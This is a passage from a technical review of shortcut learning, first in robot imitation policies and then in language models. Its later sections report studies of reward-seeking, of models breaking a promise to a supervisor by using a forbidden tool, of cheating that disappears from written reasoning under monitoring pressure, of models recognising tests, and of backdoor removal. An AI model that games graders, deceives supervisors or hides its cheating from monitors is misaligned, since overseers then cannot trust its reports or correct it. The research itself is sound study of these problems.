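DILL first trains two encoders on altered video clips. Training brings together the task encoder's embeddings of the same clip under different alterations, and the domain encoder's embeddings of different clips under the same alteration. A further penalty discourages the two encoders from carrying the same information.

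Both encoders then stay fixed while the policy trains. The policy learns to predict the task encoder's embedding of the next few frames, and it is penalized when the rest of its internal representation overlaps with the domain encoder's output. The robot runs only the policy, so the encoders add no computation during use.

Kim and colleagues tested several versions on simulated tasks that each had their own range of camera angles, then swapped the ranges.

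| Version | Success when crossed | Shortcut score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ordinary training, with the altered clips added | 2% | 0.69 |
| Predicting the future with an ordinary video encoder | 0% | 0.65 |
| DILL without prediction of the future | 62% | 0.03 |
| Full DILL | 58% | 0.05 |

The altered clips hardly helped until the policy trained against the two encoders. Predicting the future did not matter for this problem, despite the method's name. A real-robot version that used the present instead of the future also eliminated the shortcut and succeeded slightly more often (83.3% against 80.2%).

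The comparison puts augmentation at a slight disadvantage. The altered clips came from a separate collection of robot data, so the policy in the second row could still learn the link between camera angle and task from the unaltered recordings of the test tasks. Targeted augmentation would alter those recordings, but none of the versions did.

On the real robot, DILL also gave some protection against changes that were not on the list. With scene changes from the four listed families, the success rate rose from 48.3% under ordinary training to 83.8% under DILL. With cast shadows, moving backgrounds and foreground clutter, which were not on the list, it rose from 64.0% to 82.0%. All these changes are easy to see, so the results give little evidence about whether DILL protects against faint cues of an unlisted kind.

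Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the list omits starting positions, object layouts, the wording of instructions and the habits of individual demonstrators, all of which can be spurious cues. Covering them would require new kinds of alteration or a way to discover the cues automatically. They also warn that the same background may be irrelevant in one setting and part of the task in another.

DILL also leaves a gap around timing cues, because it applies each alteration uniformly to all the frames of a clip and so preserves the relation between frames. Training also pushes apart the task encoder's embeddings of different moments in the same episode. This helps the encoder represent progress, but the encoder could equally well represent it through a regularity such as elapsed time.

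### Keeping only what is relevant

A team can also specify what matters and discard the rest. The silhouettes described earlier are an extreme version, since they show the policy only the outlines of the relevant objects. A crop around the object discards less. A foveated image keeps full detail around a chosen point and blurs everything else, so the policy still has a rough view of its surroundings. The blur would weaken fine pixel traces in the surroundings, much as blurring whole images does, while keeping the detail the robot needs for its grasp.

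All of these work only if something finds the relevant region and the policy uses that region as intended. Steering a policy towards relevant features does not guarantee that it will use them as intended. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested OTTER, which uses the text of the instruction to select visual features, and GuidedVLA, which trains attention towards factors that designers have marked as relevant. OTTER succeeded on 82.2% of the original tasks but only 3.4% of the changed ones, and GuidedVLA's success rate fell from 94.8% to 8.9%. Both differ from the other models in several ways, so their poor results cannot be attributed to the selection of features.

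Zhang, Liu and colleagues instead take the choice of object away from the policy. Their system, ReGuide, uses a separate module to find the requested object, then checks whether the policy is moving the arm toward it. If not, ReGuide moves the arm to a position from which the training demonstrations approached that kind of object. The unchanged policy then performs the grasp. A trace in the background may still affect the policy's movements, but it can no longer easily send the arm to the wrong object.

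With π0.5, this raised success on the changed tasks from 39.0% to 94.5% when the simulator supplied exact object positions, and to 87.5% when the system had to find the objects from images. On a real arm, success with new combinations and unfamiliar objects rose from 15% to 90%. The designers had to specify what counts as an object and a destination, and how to recognise a good grasp position, but they did not have to list anything irrelevant. But the module that finds the object could itself rely on spurious cues, and the system would then steer the arm to the wrong place.

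Removing a whole input is a cruder method. Many policies receive the robot's joint positions along with the images. If each task in training began from a slightly different pose, a policy could identify the task from those positions before the arm had moved. Gerigk and colleagues cite *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that removing inputs prone to shortcuts can improve generalisation. They add that removing an input permanently discards information that other tasks may need.

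Removing joint positions from a policy's input protects against any cue in those numbers, named or not, but a camera that shows the arm still provides a good estimate of the arm's pose. The removed input may also be useful in ways that a test for shortcuts does not reveal. Removing the wrist camera made Liu and colleagues' arm less likely to reach for distracting objects, but it also cut the arm's rate of choosing the requested object from 88% to 48%.

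### What survives in the part that is kept

A crop or a foveated image keeps the object's own pixels, which carry the same camera and compression traces as the rest of the picture. A network can detect these traces even in a small region. Suppose the object fills 5% of a 224-by-224 image, or about 2,500 pixels, and each pixel's brightness varies randomly by about 5 grey levels. The region's average brightness then varies by only about 5/√2,500 = 0.1 levels. If one camera makes everything half a level brighter than another, a network could easily detect the difference under steady lighting, although no person would see it.

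A silhouette removes that trace, but its outline can still contain a cue to the site. The lens affects how large the object appears, the camera angle affects its shape, and the program that draws the outline may make different errors at different sites. If one site always put the cup on the left, the outline's position would also reveal the site. The input must keep that position because the policy needs it to reach the cup, so only varying the cup's placement during collection will stop the position from revealing the site.

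Restricting the image does even less to hide timing cues. A sequence of crops still shows how the object moved between frames, and the number of frames shows how long the episode has lasted. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the arm still lifted after 88% of empty grasps when the wrist camera was removed. ReGuide likewise leaves decisions during the grasp largely to the policy. When a fixed routine of descending and closing the gripper replaced the policy's actions after the handover, success on the changed tasks fell from 94.5% to 38.1%. The policy's learned skill matters a great deal at that stage, so any bad timing habits it learned with that skill can still affect the outcome.

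## Keeping rival explanations open and asking about behaviour

Restricting a policy's input and penalising visual cues each produce a single policy, which may still depend on a cue that nobody has noticed. Another approach is to train several candidates that fit the same data in different ways, then have a person choose between them. The person only has to give the right answer in a case where the candidates disagree, without having to describe the cue.

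### Cows in the desert

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, imagine a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could go by the animal or by the ground and be right every time. One labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which classifier to keep, provided that training had produced both. Ordinary training produces only one, so their method, DivDis, forces a split:

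1. Train a network with a shared body and several output layers, called heads, each of which learns to predict the training labels.
2. During training, also run the heads on unlabelled pictures from the new conditions, and penalise each pair of heads when one head's predictions reveal the other's.
3. Rank the new pictures by how much the heads disagree, ask a person to label the top few, and keep the head that gets the most right.

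The penalty in step 2 is the mutual information between two heads' predictions. Rewarding disagreement could produce a head that uses the same feature as the first and always gives the opposite answer. Mutual information is zero when the heads' predictions are independent, so with two equally common answers they would agree half the time. A head that gave every new picture the same label would also count as independent, so a further term keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix.

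Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions, so that the background always matched the bird in training.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 26.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% |
| Better of two independently trained networks | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Guessing would give 50%. The first three methods had no access to the unlabelled pictures, in which bird and background sometimes conflict, and Lee and colleagues expected these methods to fail. In a fairer comparison, two other methods trained on labelled pictures from the new conditions. DivDis did better with 4 labels than either did with 128.

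For labels chosen at random, Lee and colleagues prove that

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

labels are enough to pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. If one of two heads is always right and the other is at chance, 36 random labels give 95% confidence. With 64 heads and the same gap, the number rises only to 63. Choosing the pictures where the heads disagree is cheaper still. In a test that paired digits with pictures of vehicles, one such label was enough.

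Later methods relax parts of this approach. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) does not need the separate unlabelled data, and *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) uses a few labelled examples to give more weight to the heads that fit them best, without retraining. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) return to the case where the cue never fails in training in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, and propose learning a set of concepts instead of one.

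### A billion policies in one network

Imitation learning had a version of this idea earlier. To deal with problems like the brake light, de Haan and colleagues treat the observation as a list of n variables, any of which may or may not matter. A mask says which variables to keep, so there are 2ⁿ possible masks. They train a single network on randomly chosen masks:

π_G(x) = f(x ⊙ G, G).

G is the mask, a string of ones and zeros, and x ⊙ G is the observation with the rejected variables set to zero. In Pong, n was 30, so one network represented more than a billion policies.

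They then choose a mask in one of two ways. The first is to run the policy under different masks and record the total reward. A linear model gives each variable a weight, so each run provides information about all the masks that keep or reject the same variables. The second is to collect the situations where the policy's actions differ most between masks, ask an expert what to do there, and favour the masks under which the policy's actions match the expert's answers.

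On Hopper and on MountainCar, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, tens of trial episodes brought the policy close to one that had never received the misleading variable. GAIL, an established method that also learns by interacting with the environment, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper.

Expert queries closed only part of the gap, but few were needed. One MountainCar test used 20, whereas DAgger, in which an expert labels situations that the policy reaches, needed hundreds to get similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. On the Atari games, expert queries were ineffective, while trial runs still helped. De Haan and colleagues say this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect proxy for doing well in the game.

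In Pong, the procedure even revealed the cue. When the researchers varied the rejected variables and redrew the picture, the ball and paddles stayed the same but the printed number changed, so someone who had never suspected the number could have named it.

The list of variables is hard to obtain. A pixel is not a meaningful variable, so for the Atari games de Haan and colleagues trained another network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers. They chose the size by checking that the reconstructed frames looked right. A faint camera trace might well disappear in this compression, which would protect the policy from it, but the compression also reduced performance somewhat. If one number encoded both the trace and the cup's position, no mask could remove the trace and keep the position. Deliberately mixing the variables in MountainCar lowered the reward after 20 queries from −140 to −165.

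*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* later tested the mask method, with 100 interactions, on six simulated robots whose observations included recent history. The method earned a lower average reward than plain imitation on four of the robots and could not run on the other two because they had too many input variables. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) avoids both expert queries and rewards by varying the state in which the system starts, but its experiments covered only two small control tasks.

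### One answer about the coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the approach to the agent that runs past the coin. Their method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), is proprietary, and its inner workings are not public. The agent first trains on levels with the coin at the far right. It then explores 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. ACE uses the difference between the two sets of images to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end.

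A person looks at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate reward function and picks the function whose image shows success. The agent then trains briefly on the new levels, using the chosen one as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of both candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| Pursues the candidate that the person chose | 71.7% |

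Keeping both candidates raised the score by 6.3 points before anybody answered a question, and the answer added another 6.3. The last agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. No agent in the comparison got the same extra practice while pursuing the right-hand end, so some of the gain could come from practice. But Armstrong and colleagues saw the agent turn back for a coin it had passed, which practice at running right would not explain.

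### Why a single policy asks too late

A single policy that requests help only when it is unsure can miss errors caused by a spurious cue. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) illustrates this with a toy problem in which a spurious feature usually agrees with the intended one. The model's uncertainty reflects the correlation it has learned, so it can be highly confident about the points it gets wrong.

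*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports the same thing in CoinRun. When the agent was unsure of its next action, a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, took over for that step. Help always improved the score, but the agent rarely requested it near the coin. It mostly requested help after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already made the mistake.

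Detecting unusual observations worked better than measuring uncertainty about actions, but no better than requesting help at random moments. Random requests at least came early enough for the second agent to steer towards the coin.

Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the new levels to find out how much better the timing of help requests could be. The helper that received the game image requested help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that received only the first agent's internal features requested help less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that those features do not represent the coin at all. If so, adding new heads to the finished agent would not help either, because no head could recover the coin from those features. DivDis trains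 the shared body together with the heads, which at least creates training pressure to keep the second feature.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for learning when to request help, in which the agent never meets the expert during training. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) is a theoretical study of an agent that learns about payoffs only by querying a mentor. The analysis assumes that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as good in a similar one.

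### When the right rule is not among the candidates

A person can choose only from the candidates that training has produced. For this reason, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, call producing candidates the most critical stage. They also show that disagreement alone does not guarantee a good candidate. Suppose the correct action is "left" in two new scenes, and three candidates answer right–right, left–right and right–left. Every pair disagrees in at least one scene, yet no candidate is correct more than half the time. Benoit and colleagues prove that the same can happen with 2n − 1 candidates and n new examples.

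In practice, the heads do better than this because a network is more likely to learn some rules than others, and the intended rule is often one of the likelier ones. The choice of network therefore matters. Replacing the best pretrained network with the second best lowered performance by 10 to 20 percentage points, and no network was best on both datasets that Benoit and colleagues tried. Increasing the number of candidates from two to five did not make up the difference, and DivDis did worse with as many as 64 heads.

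Lee and colleagues found that the number of heads matters when there are more cues. They joined four small pictures into one image, and in training each picture perfectly predicted the label. With two heads, the best accuracy on the hardest picture was 51.5%, barely above chance. Four heads raised it only to 53.4%, although a network trained specifically for that picture could reach 68.7%. Both versions handled the easiest picture well. This is worrying because the intended feature is often harder to learn than the cue, so the heads are most likely to miss the intended rule.

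If a cue has no name, nobody knows how many heads to train. Rules can also combine features, and 20 features have more than a million possible combinations. If each answer eliminated half of the remaining candidates, 20 answers could in principle choose between a million. Producing the candidates is therefore harder than choosing between them. De Haan and colleagues could represent a billion candidates only because they had separated the variables first.

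### New data that separate the candidates

The unlabelled data must also contain cases where the cue and the intended feature point to different answers. Benoit and colleagues varied how often this happened. DivDis worked best when the two agreed in half of the unlabelled examples, while a related method, *Agree to Disagree* (2022), worked best when they never agreed. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points away from its best setting. Both fell to chance when the cue and the intended feature always agreed.

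An engineer can't measure that agreement for an unnamed cue. One of Lee and colleagues' own tests relied on knowing the cue at this step. Chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show the drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead. DivDis slightly improved detection in patients without a drain, from 0.717 to 0.737 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But the researchers had selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which requires knowing about drains.

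For a robot, pictures from new sites and different cameras would be a reasonable substitute, and they are easy to collect because they require no demonstrations. They would not distinguish the rival explanations if every site used the same compression. Still pictures would also not help with the copycat problem.

Asking people to compare behaviours has the same weakness. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which reward functions learned from people's preferences still relied on the wrong features, even with many comparisons. A comparison can't distinguish the cue from the intended feature if both favour the same option.

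### The price of an answer

In DFA, removing one named cue requires a failed run, a demonstration, a search and an answer, and it leaves every other cue in place. An answer about behaviour can reject several cues at once. In the earlier illustration, three heads could each follow a different signal: the object, its colour or a sensor pattern. If the object indicates "left" and the other two signals indicate "right", the answer "left" rejects both spurious heads, even if nobody has noticed the sensor pattern, whereas naming the colour would leave the policy relying on that pattern.

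People can also misjudge behaviour, but checking their answers takes little effort. If they made mistakes as often as DFA's users did when the property mattered, a single answer would pick the wrong one of two heads 21% of the time, and the majority of five independent answers would be wrong about 7% of the time.

Naming the spurious cue is more useful for the next project, because engineers can balance it when they collect new data. A scene for which someone has specified the correct behaviour doesn't explain anything, but it remains a valid test for every later version of the policy. Where suitable unlabelled data exist, it therefore makes sense to ask about behaviour first, then try to name the cue by examining what the rejected candidates were using. There is still little evidence for doing this on real robots, since DivDis was tested on classifiers, the other experiments used games and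 simple simulations, and none of them planted a faint pixel trace.

Several actions may also be right for a robot, a difficulty that classifiers mostly avoid. If the heads disagree most sharply about which way to go round the coffee table, the system will ask the user about that, and the answer will show which route the user prefers but nothing about the cue.

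## What changes when the learner perceives more than its overseers

People who list the cues a learner should ignore rely on their own perception and vocabulary, which do not improve much from year to year, while learners do improve. A more capable learner may pick up more of the cues in its data while the list grows slowly, so the list would cover a shrinking share of those cues. If so, human-specified invariances protect a strong system less well than a weak one.

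### Does the list fall behind?

Some evidence suggests that networks with more training pick up more of the faint cues. Liu and He's classifier became better than people at telling photograph collections apart only with far more training images and augmentation, and Stojnić and colleagues found stronger compression and camera traces in networks trained on the larger version of ImageNet. But both comparisons vary the data rather than the size of the network.

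The extra cues that a stronger learner perceives do harm only if together they outweigh the intended feature, and the learner may also read that feature better. In the earlier voting model, an object that the policy reads correctly 85% of the time has a weight of 1.73. A faint cue that is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, so five such cues can outvote the object when they agree. If a better learner reads the object correctly 99% of the time, the object's weight rises to 4.60 and it takes twelve such cues to outvote it. Whether the stronger learner is safer depends on whether the object's weight or the cues' combined weight grows faster, which cannot be determined just by counting the cues that people have failed to list.

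Work on shape bias supports the optimistic side, but it tests only two features that researchers had already named, shape and texture. When a picture gives one object the surface texture of another, people name the shape about 96% of the time, while most networks do so only 20% to 30% of the time. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported 87% for its largest network. However, a network that seems to follow shape may be following something else, such as a single colour channel, as the maze agents trained on a yellow line showed.

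Making a network much larger than it needs to be to fit its training data can also increase errors on the rare groups where the cue misleads, even while average error falls, as Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. A large network can memorise the few exceptions and use the cue for everything else.

Broad pretraining helps when the fine-tuning data contain enough counterexamples to the spurious cue, which robot data often do not. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, traced the advantage of pretrained models to their ability to generalise from a few counterexamples. When counterexamples were scarce, these models did as badly as models trained from scratch. If each task has its own camera, the data contain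 no counterexamples, so greater capability does not protect a policy from relying on the camera as a shortcut. VLAs with different pretrained backbones differ widely in whether they take this shortcut.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that training data can carry a trait people cannot see in it. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a properly formatted list of numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. When the teacher loved owls, a student based on GPT-4.1 nano named the owl its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different base models.

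A short calculation suggests why the base model matters. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount εΔ, where Δ is a direction and ε a small number. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in the model's outputs on some input for a small change in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJΔ. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by ηεJᵀJΔ. The component of that step in the teacher's direction is proportional to

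Δ · (ηεJᵀJΔ) = ηε‖JΔ‖²,

which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, including a list of numbers, therefore moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it is on that axis. If the two models started from different parameters, Δ is not a small change and the argument fails. It also covers only one small step, and it doesn't strictly apply to a teacher that got its trait from a prompt and not from a change in its parameters.

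Later work reproduced the effect but made it look much less robust. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3.1. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose capacity depends on a number called its rank. With Qwen, the students of a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Nief and colleagues could not check the original GPT results in this way because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

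The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The table gives the share of answers at rank 8 that mentioned wolves. Before fine-tuning, that share was 8.9%.

| Prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
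| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

A team that tested the last of these students with the Qwen prompt would have concluded that the student had no preference for wolves. Nief and colleagues found that the word "Qwen" in that prompt triggered the effect, since turning off the add-on at that word alone removed most of it.

Even this signal can be measured. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced it to the points in the sequences where student and teacher would have predicted different tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), and found that leaving those tokens out of training eliminated the effect. Comparing two models can locate these tokens, though nobody could have picked them out by reading the numbers.

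Subliminal learning supports the claim that people can miss what is in training data more than the claim that this problem grows with capability. The student is no more perceptive than its teacher, and a stronger model with a different base might learn nothing from the same numbers. The closest case in robotics would be a team that fine-tunes a VLA on runs generated by another policy from the same base model. The team could screen every video and still pass on one of that policy's habits to the VLA, though none of these experiments involved robots.

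### The grader as a cue

Language models now learn many of their skills by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores each answer. Engineers can vary the tasks, the wording and the tools, but in every environment the grader's score decides what training reinforces. In the terms used for robot data, "do what the grader rewards" is therefore a cue that holds in every training environment, and no augmentation of the inputs will make it fail.

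A trait can spread during this kind of training even if the reward never refers to it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with an equation from evolutionary biology. If s measures how much of a trait an answer shows, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability, then the average level of the trait changes by

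ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Suppose a model follows a user's hint half the time. It answers correctly in 50% of the cases where it follows the hint and 30% of the rest, or 40% overall. If a training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.12 and of each wrong one by 0.92, the average factor for answers that follow the hint is 1.02. The share of answers that follow the hint therefore rises from 50% to 51%, although the reward depended only on correctness.

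Soubki and colleagues tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a suggested answer attached. The reward did not depend on whether the model agreed with the suggestion. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The equation closely matched the measured change. Suggestions are an easy cue to deal with because an engineer can make them wrong more often, whereas the grader is harder because training has no other standard to check it against.

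Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to run a crossed test on it. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Their method changes that belief:

1. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and memos, which imply that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite.
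2. Write a matching set with the preferences swapped.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies ordinary coding tasks and compare how often they use the style.

If R(G, not D) is how often a copy uses the style when the grader favours it and the other party does not, and R(D, not G) is the rate when the preferences are swapped, the difference

R(G, not D) − R(D, not G)

is positive when the model sides with the grader. The contrast matters because a model told only about the grader might adopt its style on the assumption that users like it too.

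To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model, which had started out favouring the grader. That is plausible, but it leaves the method less well tested on the conflict between users and grader.

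They then applied it to four checkpoints (saved stages) of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while its choices in conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they implied that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. An engineer who tested the late checkpoint only with documents implying that honesty was rewarded would have judged it more trustworthy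 than the early one.

The effect varies widely between models. Reinforcement learning that taught gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points on one coding feature. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the tendency to cheat spread across coding problems much more readily in the GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3.

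### Why more variety might make it worse

More varied data usually weakens shortcuts in robot policies. Højmark and colleagues argue that it may not weaken reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader also gets full reward in each new environment. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for why traits spread. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

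Suppose a model has 10,000 practice episodes. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there and a general strategy could each get 10,000 episodes of practice. If they are split evenly across 100 environments, each local trick gets 100. If a tenth of what the model learns about the general strategy in one environment carries over to every other, that strategy gets the equivalent of 100 + 0.1 × 9,900 = 1,090 episodes in each environment.

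*Physics of RL* develops a fuller version, in which the model starts training with some probability of reasoning about reward, and both reward-seeking and local skills improve with practice. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes to become dominant. This result holds only if reward-seeking brings some advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as local skills do. The post also assumes that improving at a task through one approach does not help with the other, which it calls probably unrealistic, and it describes experiments that could test the theoretical model.

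Højmark and colleagues' results do not test the prediction about variety. Their four checkpoints came from one training run, so the comparison shows the effect of more reinforcement learning, not of more kinds of environment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as only one of several motivations that training might favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

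The same calculation also favours good general strategies. "Read the instruction and do it" carries over between environments too, which is why a third object filmed by both cameras led π0 to follow the instruction in the robot experiment described earlier. Whether a model learns to follow the instruction or the grader depends on whether the two ever call for different behaviour in training, and on which behaviour is then rewarded. Variety alone does not determine this. If a flawed grader gives higher scores to code that only looks correct, training favours the model that tracks the grader, and every additional environment with a similar flaw strengthens that effect.

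### Learning a cue's name from the model

When a model writes out its reasoning, engineers can sometimes learn from it which shortcut the model is using. To find out why a robot arm went left, an engineer has to run crossed tests, but the reasoning of some o3 checkpoints included explicit statements that they were doing something because a grader would check for it. An engineer who reads this can name the cue and then repair the grader or add an environment where the shortcut fails.

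Training a model not to write such things may teach it to leave cheating out of its reasoning without making it cheat less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning, and Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, that share stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the omissions.

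If cheating rose by the same 26% as the features associated with it, unmentioned cheating became about four times as common and openly mentioned cheating fell by only about a tenth. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. The penalty applied to words that named the cue rather than to the cue itself, and it left the reason for cheating in place.

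Reading the reasoning was still useful even after this, since nearly two-thirds of the cheating remained in the open. But leaving the reasoning alone does not make it complete. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, the o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. They also cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though there was no mention of grading in the prompt or the model's output.

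Written reasoning is therefore most helpful for cues that the model thinks about in words. A shortcut that starts with the image encoder picking up a compression mark may affect the action without the model being able to describe it, and most of the VLAs discussed so far write no reasoning. A model that can only propose cues that have names has the same limitation as a human helper when it helps people extend their list.

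### Changing the representation instead of the image

Latent adversarial training avoids the need to describe a cue or to produce an input that contains it. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the small change to an input that does the most damage, and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. The latent version makes the change inside the network. If g is the earlier layers and h the later ones, training adjusts both to

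minimise the average of max L(h(g(x) + δ), y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss, y the correct output and ε a limit on the size of the change.

An engineer may not know how to add a camera trace to a photograph or remove one. But if the policy uses the trace, its activations must differ depending on which camera took the picture, and the search for the most damaging δ can find that difference without being given a description of what it represents.

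Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested latent adversarial training on image classification, text classification and text generation. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it usually gave better protection against kinds of attack not seen in training and better performance on normal data. They also used it to remove backdoors, which are triggers planted to make a model misbehave, much like spurious cues added on purpose.

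A targeted version searches for internal changes that bring out a particular bad behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used it to remove backdoors from language models more effectively without knowing the trigger. People had to specify the unwanted behaviour instead, which is often easier than identifying the trigger, as it was when choosing between rival policies.

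None of this shows that the method would remove a naturally learned camera trace from a robot policy. The method keeps the correct output fixed while the activations change, so, like augmentation, it assumes that the change should not affect the output. If δ moves the cup's apparent position, that assumption is false, and training would teach the arm to ignore where the cup is. A small ε reduces this risk but leaves in place any cue that changes the activations by more than ε. An autoencoder's small errors were enough to make π0.5 fail almost every time, so in robot policies an ε large enough to cover such cues may also be large enough to alter information the task needs.

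Reward-seeking is a further problem because the method still needs y, the correct output. If y comes from the grader, making the model produce y more reliably will not separate the intended goal from the grader's approval.

### From robot arms to general agents

Højmark and colleagues compare a reward-seeker to the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. In both cases, two different rules scored equally well in training. That part of the comparison holds for a learner of any size, as does the theorem that the stable feature cannot be identified from pooled data without environment labels.

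It is hard to predict from one kind of system how another will use cues that its overseers cannot perceive. Many of the robot results come from a few hundred demonstrations in which the planted cue was always reliable. A general agent learns from far more varied material, where most backgrounds and camera traces will sometimes fail to match the task, so π0's 100% shortcut rate is weak evidence of how often such an agent would rely on a wall's colour. Imitation training also involves no grader, and the robot experiments never required a policy to represent how anyone would score it.

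Testing also changes, because the learner may recognise the test. A robot arm that follows the background will do so whether or not the trial is a test. Højmark and colleagues show models that recognised a choice between grader and user as a test, and one of them picked the user because it expected graders to reward that. This is partly why the team implanted beliefs through fine-tuning instead of stating them in the prompt. A general agent may treat the crossing in a crossed test as a cue, so the test can fail in a way that the block-placing experiments could not.
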